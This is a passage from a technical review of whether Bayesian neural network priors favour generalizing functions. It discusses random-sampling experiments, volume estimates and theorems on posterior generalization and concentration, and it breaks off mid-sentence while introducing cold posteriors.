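Gelada and Buckman's criticism is about how guess and check compares with chance rather than with SGD. A prior with no preference for functions that generalize would leave average accuracy at 50%. Fitting sixteen images raised it to 82.8%, so for this task the prior clearly favours functions that generalize. SGD reached 96.3%, which shows that it adds a further preference that a BNN with an exact posterior would lack.

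A BNN may lose less than this gap suggests, because it averages the predictions of many networks, whereas 82.8% is the mean accuracy of single networks. If the networks make their mistakes on different images, the majority can be right on every image, but averaging doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. With a mean of 82.8%, the accuracy of the averaged prediction could be anywhere from about 66% to 100%.

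Guess and check also ignores how confident a network is in the training labels, whereas the usual likelihood for classifiers is higher when the network is more confident in them. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with lower normalized loss did better on test images, so a BNN with the usual likelihood might generalize better than guess and check. But if the weights drawn from the prior are so large that every network fitting the training data is almost certain of the labels, the two methods have nearly the same posterior.

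### Wider and deeper networks

Chiang and colleagues also reported that random networks generalize better when they are wider. Peleg and Hein trace this to how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss. They divided a network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, which overstates how steeply the output can change with the input, by an amount that can differ between architectures. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by the steepest slope they found at any training or test image, so that the result approximates an image's distance from the decision boundary. Among networks whose loss, normalized this way, lay within a fixed range, accuracy fell as width increased.

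Because the choice of normalization can reverse the answer, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network on pairs of classes, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10:

| Change | Random networks that fit | Networks trained by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | Accuracy mostly unchanged | Accuracy improves |
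| More layers | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or stays the same |

The share of random draws that fit the data, which estimates P(D), also stayed constant as the networks widened. This agrees with the theory of wide networks, in which the function prior converges to a fixed Gaussian process. If the function prior hardly changes, its posterior hardly changes either, so the benefit of width must come from SGD. Adding layers made random networks less likely to fit, and both methods did worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They expect deeper random networks to do well with enough data, as trained ones do, but guess and check takes too much computation to test this.

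### Estimating volumes when guessing is too expensive

Physicists have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, because the arrangements of interest can be far too rare to find by chance. One solution is the Wang–Landau method, which moves between arrangements in small random steps and avoids energies it has already visited often. For a neural network, weight settings replace the arrangements, and training and test performance replace the energy.

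Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this method to a small fully connected network that learns to classify points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with no training errors, the ones that took up most of the volume had very high test accuracy. Accuracy rose with depth, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein found on images.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to several machine-learning tasks. They moved through weight space using molecular dynamics, which physicists developed to simulate the motion of atoms, and estimated how the volume at each level of training loss is spread over levels of test performance. At low training loss, the volume usually peaked at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. They call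 this the high-entropy advantage because entropy in physics is the logarithm of such a volume. The advantage vanished in one example once the network was wide enough, and in the 2026 journal version they report that it is stronger in narrower networks.

Members of the same group have since studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only after much more training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that the high-entropy advantage is larger in this setting because gradient methods can get trapped in solutions that fit but do not generalize. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) studies networks that have already learned arithmetic with remainders. After they also memorized new, noisy examples, high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common gradient method, dropped to about 75%.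 On these tasks, a typical network that fits the data can be better than one found by training.

### Random sampling with up to 600 examples

Peleg and Hein found that typical networks that fit the training data generalize worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues found that they generalize as well or better. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, and Yang and colleagues far more. They used the Wang–Landau method to study dataset sizes in between.

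Pakman and colleagues' networks have binary weights (+1 or −1), so the quantity to estimate is g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly. Their algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q) and improves it during a random walk:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically between three and nine) and compute the new counts A′ and Q′.
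2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue.

Suppose one pair is currently estimated to have 1,000 times as many settings as its neighbour. The walk then accepts every proposed step from the common pair to the rare one, but only one in 1,000 of the proposed steps back. If the estimates are right, this exactly cancels the difference in the number of settings, and the walk spends equal time at both pairs. If the walk visits a pair too often, the estimate for that pair was too low, and step 3 raises it. Each square root halves the logarithm of f, and after 17 halvings the corrections are small enough for the run to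 end.

The walk can reach a perfect fit through networks that make a few training errors, so it does not have to hit one by luck, as guess and check does. To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a 10-percentage-point range around the peak. They divided this range among four or six walks that occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run still took 645 hours, with about 969 million steps per walk.

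They studied three convolutional networks with ten output classes. The base network has 75,958 weights, a deeper one with a second convolutional layer has 76,282, and a wider one with 128 hidden units instead of 64 has 151,862. The datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a gradient method for binary weights, using either all the examples at every step (full-batch) or small random batches (SGD). The table gives test accuracy in percent for the base, deeper and wider networks, in that order. The figures for random networks mark the peak of g among perfect fits:

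| Dataset and training examples | Random networks that fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 29.5 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 55.2 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 46.2 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 70.5 / 68.7 | 83.2 / 78.8 / 84.1 | 78.3 / 77.0 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 72.9 / 77.1 | 88.5 / 85.5 / 89.0 | 81.7 / 80.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 32.4 / 33.4 | 58.8 / 53.6 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 49.9 / 59.0 |
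| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 61.5 / 62.0 | 76.5 / 72.8 / 77.5 | 69.4 / 67.6 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 65.6 / 68.1 | 76.4 / 71.0 / 79.6 | 75.7 / 72.4 / 79.8 |

The number of networks falls so steeply on both sides of the peak that a randomly drawn network that fits the data will almost certainly have close to the accuracy shown. The peaks sharpened with more data.

The random networks reach about 30% accuracy with 30 examples and between 66% and 77% with 600, while a uniform prior over labellings would leave accuracy at 10%. A prior that gives every binary network the same probability therefore favours functions that generalize on both datasets.

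Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the advantage of gradient training shrinks as the data grow, from 17–30 percentage points with 30 examples to 5–14 with 600. They infer that the training algorithm's preference is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture has more influence as the data increase. This would reconcile the earlier results.

Their numbers support the first half of this claim better than the second. Every gap narrowed between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the gap to full-batch gradient descent narrowed in five of six cases, but the gap to SGD narrowed in only three and widened slightly in the others. Some narrowing is also inevitable when both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the random base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from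 1.6 to 1.4. The trained networks' accuracies are also noisy, with standard deviations of up to 10 points. Predicting whether the gap would close with tens of thousands of examples requires extrapolating from these results.

Wider random networks did better than the base network in five of six cases, by up to 2.4 points, while extra depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peleg and Hein about width and depth to the particular networks and datasets used. They also caution that binary networks of this size differ from standard networks, whose weights vary continuously. The prior here is uniform over the signs of the weights, with every magnitude fixed, so the result carries over to a Gaussian prior only by analogy.

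### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the prior mass near one particular solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move away from them in a random direction. They record the distance r at which the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, normally an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats. After repeating this for many directions, they compute

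volume ≈ (S/n) × average of rⁿ

where n is the number of weights and S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. To get a probability, they weight the points along each direction by the density of the Gaussian from which training draws its starting weights.

For the language model Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights, the estimate is about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸). That denominator has about 360 million zeros, or roughly 12 per weight. The estimate depends heavily on the allowed difference. The measured volume grew approximately as that difference to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights, so allowing 0.1 nats instead of 0.01 would remove about 15 million zeros.

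The estimate is also likely to be much too low. With a million weights, a direction in which r is just 1% longer contributes about 10^4,300 times as much to the average of rⁿ. The true average therefore depends on exceptionally long directions, which random sampling almost never finds. Scherlis and Belrose write that the simplest version of their estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance of being too high by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m. They can therefore treat the result as a lower bound and prefer higher estimates. They raised the estimate by using information that the Adam training algorithm already stores to sample flat directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They still do not know how close the estimate is to the true value.

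A tiny probability does not by itself count against the prior, because any very specific function has one and the estimate covers only one region of weight space. Comparing networks that generalize well with networks that generalize badly could be more relevant. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They also trained one copy to do badly on a separate set of images. Both copies fitted the ordinary training images, but the sabotaged copy generalized worse and had the smaller local volume at the end of training. Its volume had been larger than the other copy's for much of training, and became smaller only when the sabotaged copy began to overfit.

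This agrees with the volume hypothesis. But predictions depend on the sums R(x) and W(x) over all regions, and the method does not count the regions of each kind.

### Does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

Most of what researchers know about how well large networks generalize comes from networks trained by gradient descent, and it is tempting to credit the prior with their success. Scherlis and Belrose write down what this would require. Let A be a region of good networks and B a region of bad ones, both with low training loss. The odds that training ends in A instead of B are

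(prior mass of A / prior mass of B) × (pull towards A / pull towards B)

where the pull is the average factor by which training raises the probability density within a region. If trained networks end up in A 1,000 times as often as in B, A may simply have 1,000 times the prior mass. But B could also have 1,000 times the mass of A, with training favouring A by a factor of a million. An exact posterior would then nearly always choose B. The success of training is evidence for a good prior only if the second factor is close to 1, which means that training must reach the regions that fit about as often as posterior sampling would.

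In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. They repeated the training from a million random starts, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and recorded how the network labelled 100 test images. They then drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior and recorded their labels for the same test images.

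There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the test images. Both methods put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of labellings, and for the most common ones the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 labellings that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. On average, the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and the posterior samples misclassified 1.61%.

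Even without the comparison, the posterior's low error shows that the prior favours accurate labellings by an enormous factor. A typical posterior sample makes one or two errors, whereas only about one in 10²⁵ of all possible labellings has three or fewer, and more than half have between 47 and 53.

Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for other gradient methods, convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM (a network for sequences) on film reviews, and a non-image dataset with 301 training examples. Adding max-pooling, a standard component of image classifiers, to a convolutional network made the most accurate labelling they found more probable, both under training and under the posterior. They conclude that the architecture's preference among functions is the main reason networks generalize, and that the training algorithm makes a smaller difference.

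Peleg and Hein object that Mingard and colleagues drew their posterior samples from the Gaussian process that the network would approach at infinite width, rather than from the network itself. The comparison therefore need not hold for practical networks. The network's layers were fairly wide, which should keep the error small, but the experiment cannot confirm this. In the main comparison, Mingard and colleagues also treated the labels as numbers with Gaussian noise to make exact sampling possible. With the usual classification loss, they needed a further approximation, and the agreement was looser.

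The agreement may also be less specific to these methods than it looks. Mingard and colleagues noticed that the networks' errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling of all 100 images is roughly the product of separate error rates for each image. Any two methods that are about 98% accurate and have trouble with the same ambiguous digits will then agree on the probabilities of the common labellings, even if the methods work differently.

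Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training draws exact samples from the posterior. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights fastest in the steepest directions, and the resulting distribution generally does not match the posterior's shape. Random noise in the updates could correct this if it were equally strong in all directions, but in practice it is stronger in the steep ones. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate low-loss regions in proportion to their prior mass. This weaker claim would be enough to make the second factor in the odds close to 1.

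Peleg and Hein's experiment contradicts even the weaker claim when data are scarce. With 16 images, guess and check, which samples from the exact posterior of a finite network, averages 82.8% accuracy, while properly initialized SGD averages 96.3%, so training must strongly favour some of the networks that fit over others. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images, which leave much less room for two methods to differ in accuracy, so the two findings are compatible. A trained network's success is weak evidence about its prior after a handful of examples and better evidence after thousands, though the direct support for the latter comes from wide networks on easy two-class tasks.

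## What has been proved about standard priors?

Random draws can test a prior only on small networks or small datasets. Theorems can cover larger ones where their assumptions hold. The most general theorem applies to any prior and converts the prior mass of the true function into a number of training examples.

Suppose there are two classes, every training label is correct, and the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. Let p be the total prior probability of the networks that give the right label at every input that can occur. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that with

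N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

training examples, a network drawn from the posterior mislabels less than a fraction ε of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. (The proof needs p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.) The error is therefore at most of order ln(1/p)/N.

### Counting the guesses

The proof treats posterior sampling as drawing random networks from the prior until one fits the training data. The list of draws can be fixed before seeing any data. If each draw has probability p of computing the true function, the first network that does so appears after 1/p draws on average. That network fits every correctly labelled training set, so the search never goes past it and effectively chooses among about 1/p networks that do not depend on the data. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N. Once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε, it is unlikely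 that any such network among those 1/p fits.

If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the list has about 10³⁰¹ entries. For an error below 1% with 95% probability, the formula gives (693 + 11)/0.01, or about 70,400 examples. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits all of them with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁷, so even a list ten times as long would probably contain no bad network that fits.

By comparison, a uniform prior over all binary labellings of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs assigns the target a mass of 2^−1,048,576. The formula then gives a sample size of about 73 million, some 70 times the number of inputs. The bound is loose here, but under this prior the training examples provide no information about unseen inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, 70,400 random examples cover about 6.5% of them and leave a sampled function with an error of about 47%.

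The same argument shows that, with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 100,000 examples, networks with an error of 1% or more make up less than about one part in 10²² of the posterior, except on similarly rare training sets. The bound also applies to a BNN's averaged prediction. With two classes, the BNN's most probable label is wrong only where networks making up at least half of the posterior are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the average error rate of a single network sampled from the posterior.

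This proof uses nothing specific to neural networks, so learning anything about standard priors requires finding out how large p is for realistic targets.

### A narrow network inside a wide one

Buzaglo and colleagues bound p for wide networks by assuming that a narrower network of the same depth, called the teacher, computes the true labels. Each weight in the wide network, called the student, independently takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

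The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the surplus units do not affect the copies. A surplus unit has no effect on the copies if the weights from it to them are zero. Its incoming weights and its connections to other surplus units can take any values. Each weight that needs a particular value multiplies the probability by 1/Q, and the free weights do not change it. If C weights need particular values, p is at least Q^−C.

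For a fully connected network, C is the sum over layers of d*(d′ + 1), where d* is the teacher's width in that layer and d′ is the student's width in the layer before. C is smaller if each unit has a multiplier that scales its input, as in networks with batch normalization, because setting that multiplier to zero removes the effect of all the unit's incoming weights.

As an example, take 100 inputs, two hidden layers and four possible values per weight. The teacher has 10 units in each hidden layer and the student has 1,000. The last column applies the sample bound for an error of 10% with 95% probability:

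| Network | Weights that need particular values | Examples needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own architecture | 1,131 | 16,000 |
| Student with multipliers | 5,112 | 71,000 |
| Student without multipliers | 12,021 | 167,000 |
| Student, if every weight mattered | 1,103,001 | 15.3 million |

Doubling the width of the student's hidden layers roughly quadruples its number of weights, but the number that must have particular values rises only to 23,021, or to 9,112 with multipliers.

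The count ignores the roughly 10³⁰ ways per layer of choosing which student units copy the teacher. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of p, including them would remove only about 140 of the 16,700 nats for the network without multipliers.

This proves that a prior that is uniform over weight values can still give some functions much higher probability than others. It favours functions that need few precisely set weights, and a function that reproduces many wrong labels usually needs more of them than a simple correct one. Gelada and Buckman infer that a smooth weight prior gives an indifferent function prior, but this inference fails for these networks whenever a narrow teacher exists.

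Whether one exists for real data is unknown. The bound depends on the teacher's size, the number of values per weight and, more weakly, the student's width. Buzaglo and colleagues work backwards from the test errors of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet, using the corresponding bound for convolutional networks, in which channels replace units:

| Student | Test error | Teacher's channels per layer, relative to the student | Teacher's weights |
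|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30% | 12.5% | about 241,000 |
| ResNet50 | 25% | 5% | about 159,000 |

The bound can account for ResNet18's error only if a teacher network with an eighth as many channels and only four possible values per weight labels every image correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. They also cannot search reliably for such a teacher, because small networks are hard to train. They extend the theorem to imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

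Narrowness also restricts what a fully connected teacher can compute. If its first hidden layer has fewer units than the network has inputs, some changes to the input cannot affect its output. This matters less for convolutional networks, whose input typically has only three colour channels.

The usual Gaussian prior is continuous rather than uniform over a finite set of values, and it gives exact zeros probability zero. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version of the bound for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, no offsets and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. Each unit's incoming weights have a random direction and a fixed length, which is close to a Gaussian prior in high dimensions. The student only has to match the teacher approximately, but the training inputs must stay a minimum angle away from the boundary where each teacher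 unit changes slope. On Gaussian inputs, this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the continuous bound was no better than the one for quantized weights. They prove no corresponding bound for deep networks with continuous Gaussian weights.

### When some labels are wrong

A posterior that requires a perfect fit behaves differently when the labels contain errors. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study random networks that fit every training label after noise has flipped each one with probability η. If the flips are independent of the inputs, the expected error of such a network on equally noisy test labels approaches

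2η(1 − η)

as the data grow. With 10% noise this is 18%, while the best possible predictor has an error of 10%. Measured against the correct labels, the sampled network's error approaches 10%. It is as if the network copied the teacher and then flipped its answers at the same rate as the noise.

More data does not remove this error, because it also brings more wrong labels to fit. When 10% of N labels are wrong, recording which ones takes about 0.47N bits. Harel and colleagues build a network in which one part copies the teacher, another part memorizes the wrong labels using about 0.47N binary weights, and the last layers combine the two, with all other units switched off. The prior mass of networks that fit is therefore at least about 2^(−0.47N). The logarithm of this mass grows in proportion to N, so dividing it by N gives a constant rather than a quantity that shrinks to zero. For noise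 that depends on the inputs, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 28% on the error with noisy labels.

The theorem covers networks of at least 16 layers whose inputs, weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. Engineers use similar networks on devices with little computing power, but the usual BNN is very different. The required width grows faster than N^(3/4), where N is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, N^(3/4) is about 3,300 before further factors are included. Harel and colleagues concede that the required width may be impractical for real datasets.

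A BNN also does not have to fit every label. If its likelihood allows for 10% noise, a network that disagrees with 10% of the labels can keep substantial posterior probability. The theorem gives the error of single sampled networks, and averaging their predictions might cancel some of that error, so it does not establish how much accuracy a BNN would lose.

### A wide network whose prior learns nothing

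For one class of problems, a standard weight prior has exactly the defect that Gelada and Buckman suspected. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorization, in which the learner has to recover a hidden table of numbers W* from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it. In a table of rank one, for instance, every entry is a row number times a column number. The network represents its guess as a product of weight matrices,

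W = W_d × … × W₂ × W₁

possibly with a nonlinearity between them. Its width is the size of the inner matrices and its depth is the number d of factors. Generalization means getting the right answer for weighted sums that the measurements leave undetermined.

The first theorem applies to guess and check with independent zero-mean weights, including Gaussian ones, scaled so that signals do not grow with width. As the width increases, the probability of generalizing to a given accuracy approaches its value without training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between these probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

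This happens because, in the Gaussian-process limit of a very wide network, the entries of W become independent Gaussian variables, so knowing some weighted sums provides no information about sums in perpendicular directions. The theorem requires a nonlinearity with σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh, or no nonlinearity. Each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and this requirement makes the outputs for two such inputs uncorrelated. Photographs overlap far more than these inputs do, so a wide network can give them correlated outputs. The theorem therefore does not imply that wide image classifiers learn nothing.

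Gradient descent, by contrast, can recover the table. An earlier theorem shows that, with two factors and no nonlinearity, it does so with high probability if it starts from small weights and the measurements preserve the size of low-rank tables well enough. In this case, the training algorithm supplies a preference that the prior lacks.

Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, a single pattern dominates the product. If each factor weakened the second-strongest pattern by 30% relative to the strongest, the second would have less than 3% of the strongest pattern's strength after ten factors. A deep prior therefore concentrates on tables close to rank one. The second theorem shows that the probability of a poor result under guess and check falls at least as fast as 1/d. It assumes that W* has rank one, that there is no nonlinearity, and that the prior rescales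 the product to a fixed size. The deep prior does well because the target is the kind of table it favours, and the theorem does not cover targets of higher rank.

Experiments with 5 × 5 tables of rank one and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. In networks with two factors, the performance of guess and check fell to chance level as width grew. At a fixed width of five, it improved with depth up to ten factors and approached that of gradient descent. The pattern also held for leaky ReLU units, which the theorems do not cover. With ordinary ReLU units, guess and check was infeasible because it needed too many draws.

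The width theorem leaves one technical gap because it keeps the required closeness of fit to the measurements fixed as the width grows. A tolerance that becomes stricter with width might restore generalization, and an appendix to the paper rules this out only under stronger assumptions. The width theorem covers the Gaussian starting distribution usually used in practice, but the depth theorem's rescaled linear products are mainly a theoretical model.

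### Exactly zero error

Measurements without noise can give a stronger guarantee when the outputs are real numbers. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that a randomly drawn interpolating network computes the true function exactly, with probability 1, once the number of examples reaches

(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1

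Each example is an equation that the weights must satisfy, and it typically removes one dimension from the set of wrong weights that still fit. The correct weights satisfy every equation, so their set keeps its dimension. Once the wrong set has the lower dimension, its volume is zero relative to the correct set, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

The network of multiplied weight pairs used by Kobialka and colleagues gives a simple case. It has 2M weights, but only the slope matters, so the correct weights form a set of dimension 2M − 1. The formula gives two examples, however large M is. (One is in fact enough, since a single noiseless point away from the origin determines the slope.)

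For a fully connected student whose teacher has the same depth, the required number of examples is the earlier count of constrained weights plus one. In the case with 1,000 units per hidden layer, that is 12,022. For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues show that the number of teacher weights plus one is enough, regardless of the student's size.

The deep linear result adds little to elementary algebra. A deep linear network computes a linear function plus a constant, and with m inputs, m + 1 examples in general position determine that function. The teacher's first layer alone has at least m + 1 parameters, so the theorem never requires fewer than m + 1 examples. In experiments with networks of two, four and six layers, Yoshida and colleagues drew 1,000 random networks for each training-set size, accepting a training loss below 0.01 instead of an exact fit. Test loss was low by the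 predicted number of examples, as expected, but not exactly zero.

The theorem requires the student and teacher networks to be analytic functions, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units qualify, but ReLU networks do not. The labels must be noiseless real numbers, the weights must lie in a bounded region, and some setting of the student's weights must reproduce the teacher exactly. The sampling distribution can be any smooth density on the set of weights that fit the training data exactly, including a Gaussian cut off at a large distance.

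This generality limits what we can learn about priors from the theorem. Its conclusion is the same for a helpful prior density and an unhelpful one, because exact real-valued labels rule out almost every wrong parameter setting under both. With finite precision or a little noise, wrong settings that nearly fit the labels have positive volume, and the prior again determines how much. Yoshida and colleagues bound the error of networks that fit almost exactly, but how close the fit must be depends on unspecified constants.

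They also tested LeNet on MNIST, training 2,000 networks for each training-set size with Adam because guess and check was too slow. The test losses were consistent with their estimated threshold, and they report similar results from a gradient-free search method. However, networks found by Adam are not samples from the posterior.

### Posterior concentration

Statisticians also study how fast a posterior concentrates around the true function. This approach allows for noise and does not require any network to match that function exactly. A posterior concentrates at rate r(n) if, as the number of examples n grows, almost all its probability ends up within a distance of order r(n) from the true function. Distance is measured as the root-mean-square difference over the input distribution.

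The standard proof needs two conditions, stated here without their constants:

- The prior puts a mass of at least e^(−n r²) on functions within about r of the truth.
- Nearly all the remaining mass lies on a set of limited complexity, one that about e^(n r²) balls of radius r can cover. Whatever lies outside this set has much less mass than the neighbourhood of the truth.

The prior mass of the neighbourhood of the truth corresponds to p in the guessing argument, and the covering balls correspond to the list of candidates. With 10,000 examples and r = 0.1, the neighbourhood needs a mass of only e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁴³. The second condition limits how many different wrong functions the data must rule out.

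Until recently, the proofs for deep BNNs did not cover the ordinary Gaussian prior. They relied on approximating networks whose weights were either mostly zero or increasingly large, which led to priors that favour exact zeros or have heavy tails. A standard Gaussian gives a weight of 100 a density e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times lower than its peak, so it puts far too little mass near networks with very large weights. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, show that fully connected networks with weights below a fixed size can approximate smooth functions just as well. They then prove concentration for independent Gaussian priors at the rate

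n^(−β/(2β + d)) × (log n)^γ, for any γ > 2

where d is the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true function is. With β = 2, for instance, the function has a bounded first derivative that changes at a limited rate. The rate is near-minimax, which means that no method can do better for the hardest function of that smoothness, apart from the logarithmic factor. The result covers regression with Gaussian noise and two-class problems with random labels. In the latter, the posterior concentrates on the true class probabilities.

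The rate depends heavily on the number of inputs. For β = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data with one input, 128 times with ten, and 2¹⁵³⁸ times with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Kong and Kim prove a much faster rate for functions built in stages from simpler ones. If each simpler function takes at most three inputs and has β = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, however many inputs the whole function has. That image labels have such a structure is an assumption about the world, much like the assumption of a narrow teacher.

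The theorem's condition on the prior is easy to meet. On any fixed range of weights, the prior density of each weight must stay above a positive constant that does not depend on the size of the network. The most common BNN prior, N(0, α²I) with a fixed α, satisfies this condition, as do Laplace priors and many hierarchical ones. Theorists often study very wide networks using a Gaussian whose variance is inversely proportional to the width, and this prior fails the condition because its density at a weight of 1 is already about 10⁻²¹ at a width of 100 and keeps falling as the width grows.

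The restriction on network size is more serious. The depth must grow like log n and the width like n^(d/(2(2β + d))), so the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples. With β = 2, d = 10 and 50,000 examples, the width is about 48 times an unspecified constant. The networks in the random-label experiments had more than a million weights for 50,000 images, and the theorem does not cover networks with far more weights than examples.

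Choosing the width also requires knowing β. Kong and Kim avoid this by putting a prior on the width, proportional to exp(−(log n)⁵ × width²). With 50,000 examples, this prior makes a width of 1 about e^445,000 times as probable as a width of 2. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks or transformers.

A rate guarantees little at a given sample size because it leaves out constants. Even if all the constants equal 1, the formula for one input and β = 2 gives an error of about 1.5 at 50,000 examples, mostly because of the logarithms. For a function with values between −1 and 1, always predicting zero gives a smaller error. The formula falls below 0.1 only after more than a billion examples. The actual posterior may be much more accurate, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

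Concentration also does not imply calibration. Suppose that at some sample size a posterior is centred 0.05 from the truth with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that both numbers then shrink at the same rate. The posterior concentrates on the truth, but its 95% interval always misses it. Kong and Kim expect results about uncertainty to hold for BNNs, as they do for some other Bayesian models, but write that nobody has proved them yet.

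### When predictions become confident

*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* examines larger networks, using a prior simple enough to give the predictive distribution an exact formula. The inner weights can take only a finite number of settings, while the output weights keep a Gaussian prior. With the inner weights fixed, the output layer is again a linear regression, so the BNN's predictive distribution is a weighted average of Gaussians, one for each inner setting. Each Gaussian is weighted in proportion to its setting's prior probability times the marginal likelihood of the training data under that setting.

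In one set of experiments, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 inner settings from a Gaussian for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the cases they plotted, training data made the predictions less uncertain than they were under the prior. But the predictive distribution could have several peaks, because inner settings that explained the data about equally well made different predictions. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings had a noticeable weight. With 100 or 1,000 inputs, a single setting often dominated when there were about as many examples as hidden units.

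A sample of 200,000 settings is tiny for a network with, say, 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, which has 10,000 inner weights. A continuous prior might contain a much better setting that dominates all the others, or many intermediate ones that fill the gaps between the peaks. To address the first possibility, Fisher and Marzouk constructed inner settings designed to make the marginal likelihood nearly as high as possible, and put the prior on 1,000 of them. These settings still gave different predictions for new inputs. As the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grew in proportion, the variance of the predictive distribution increased.

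These constructed settings depend on the training labels, so nobody could choose them as a prior in advance. They show that many near-optimal explanations of the data can coexist, but not how much mass an ordinary Gaussian prior assigns to them. The result is also compatible with Kong and Kim's theorem, in which the number of inputs stays fixed and the examples eventually outnumber the weights. When the numbers of inputs and hidden units grow in proportion to the number of examples, the number of weights grows roughly with its square.

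## How well does the posterior predict when it is computed accurately?

Gelada and Buckman suggested that the true posterior would be useless, and that BNNs may predict well in practice only because approximate methods miss it. They also said that simpler approaches, such as ensembles, consistently outperform BNNs.

If they are right, predictions should get worse as sampling gets more accurate. In the extreme case of a blind prior, accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images would be 10%, and the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the right label, would be 2.303 nats. If Wilson and Izmailov are right, accurate sampling should still predict well, and better than a single trained network, because averaging over many networks helps. The result could also fall in between, with the posterior predicting far better than chance but worse than ordinary training.

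### A posterior that improves when cooled

The first large test seemed to favour the critics. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of two networks with the prior N(0, I). One was a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) for CIFAR-10. The other, a CNN-LSTM, combined convolutional layers with a network for sequences and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They also sampled sharpened or flattened versions of each posterior,

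p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

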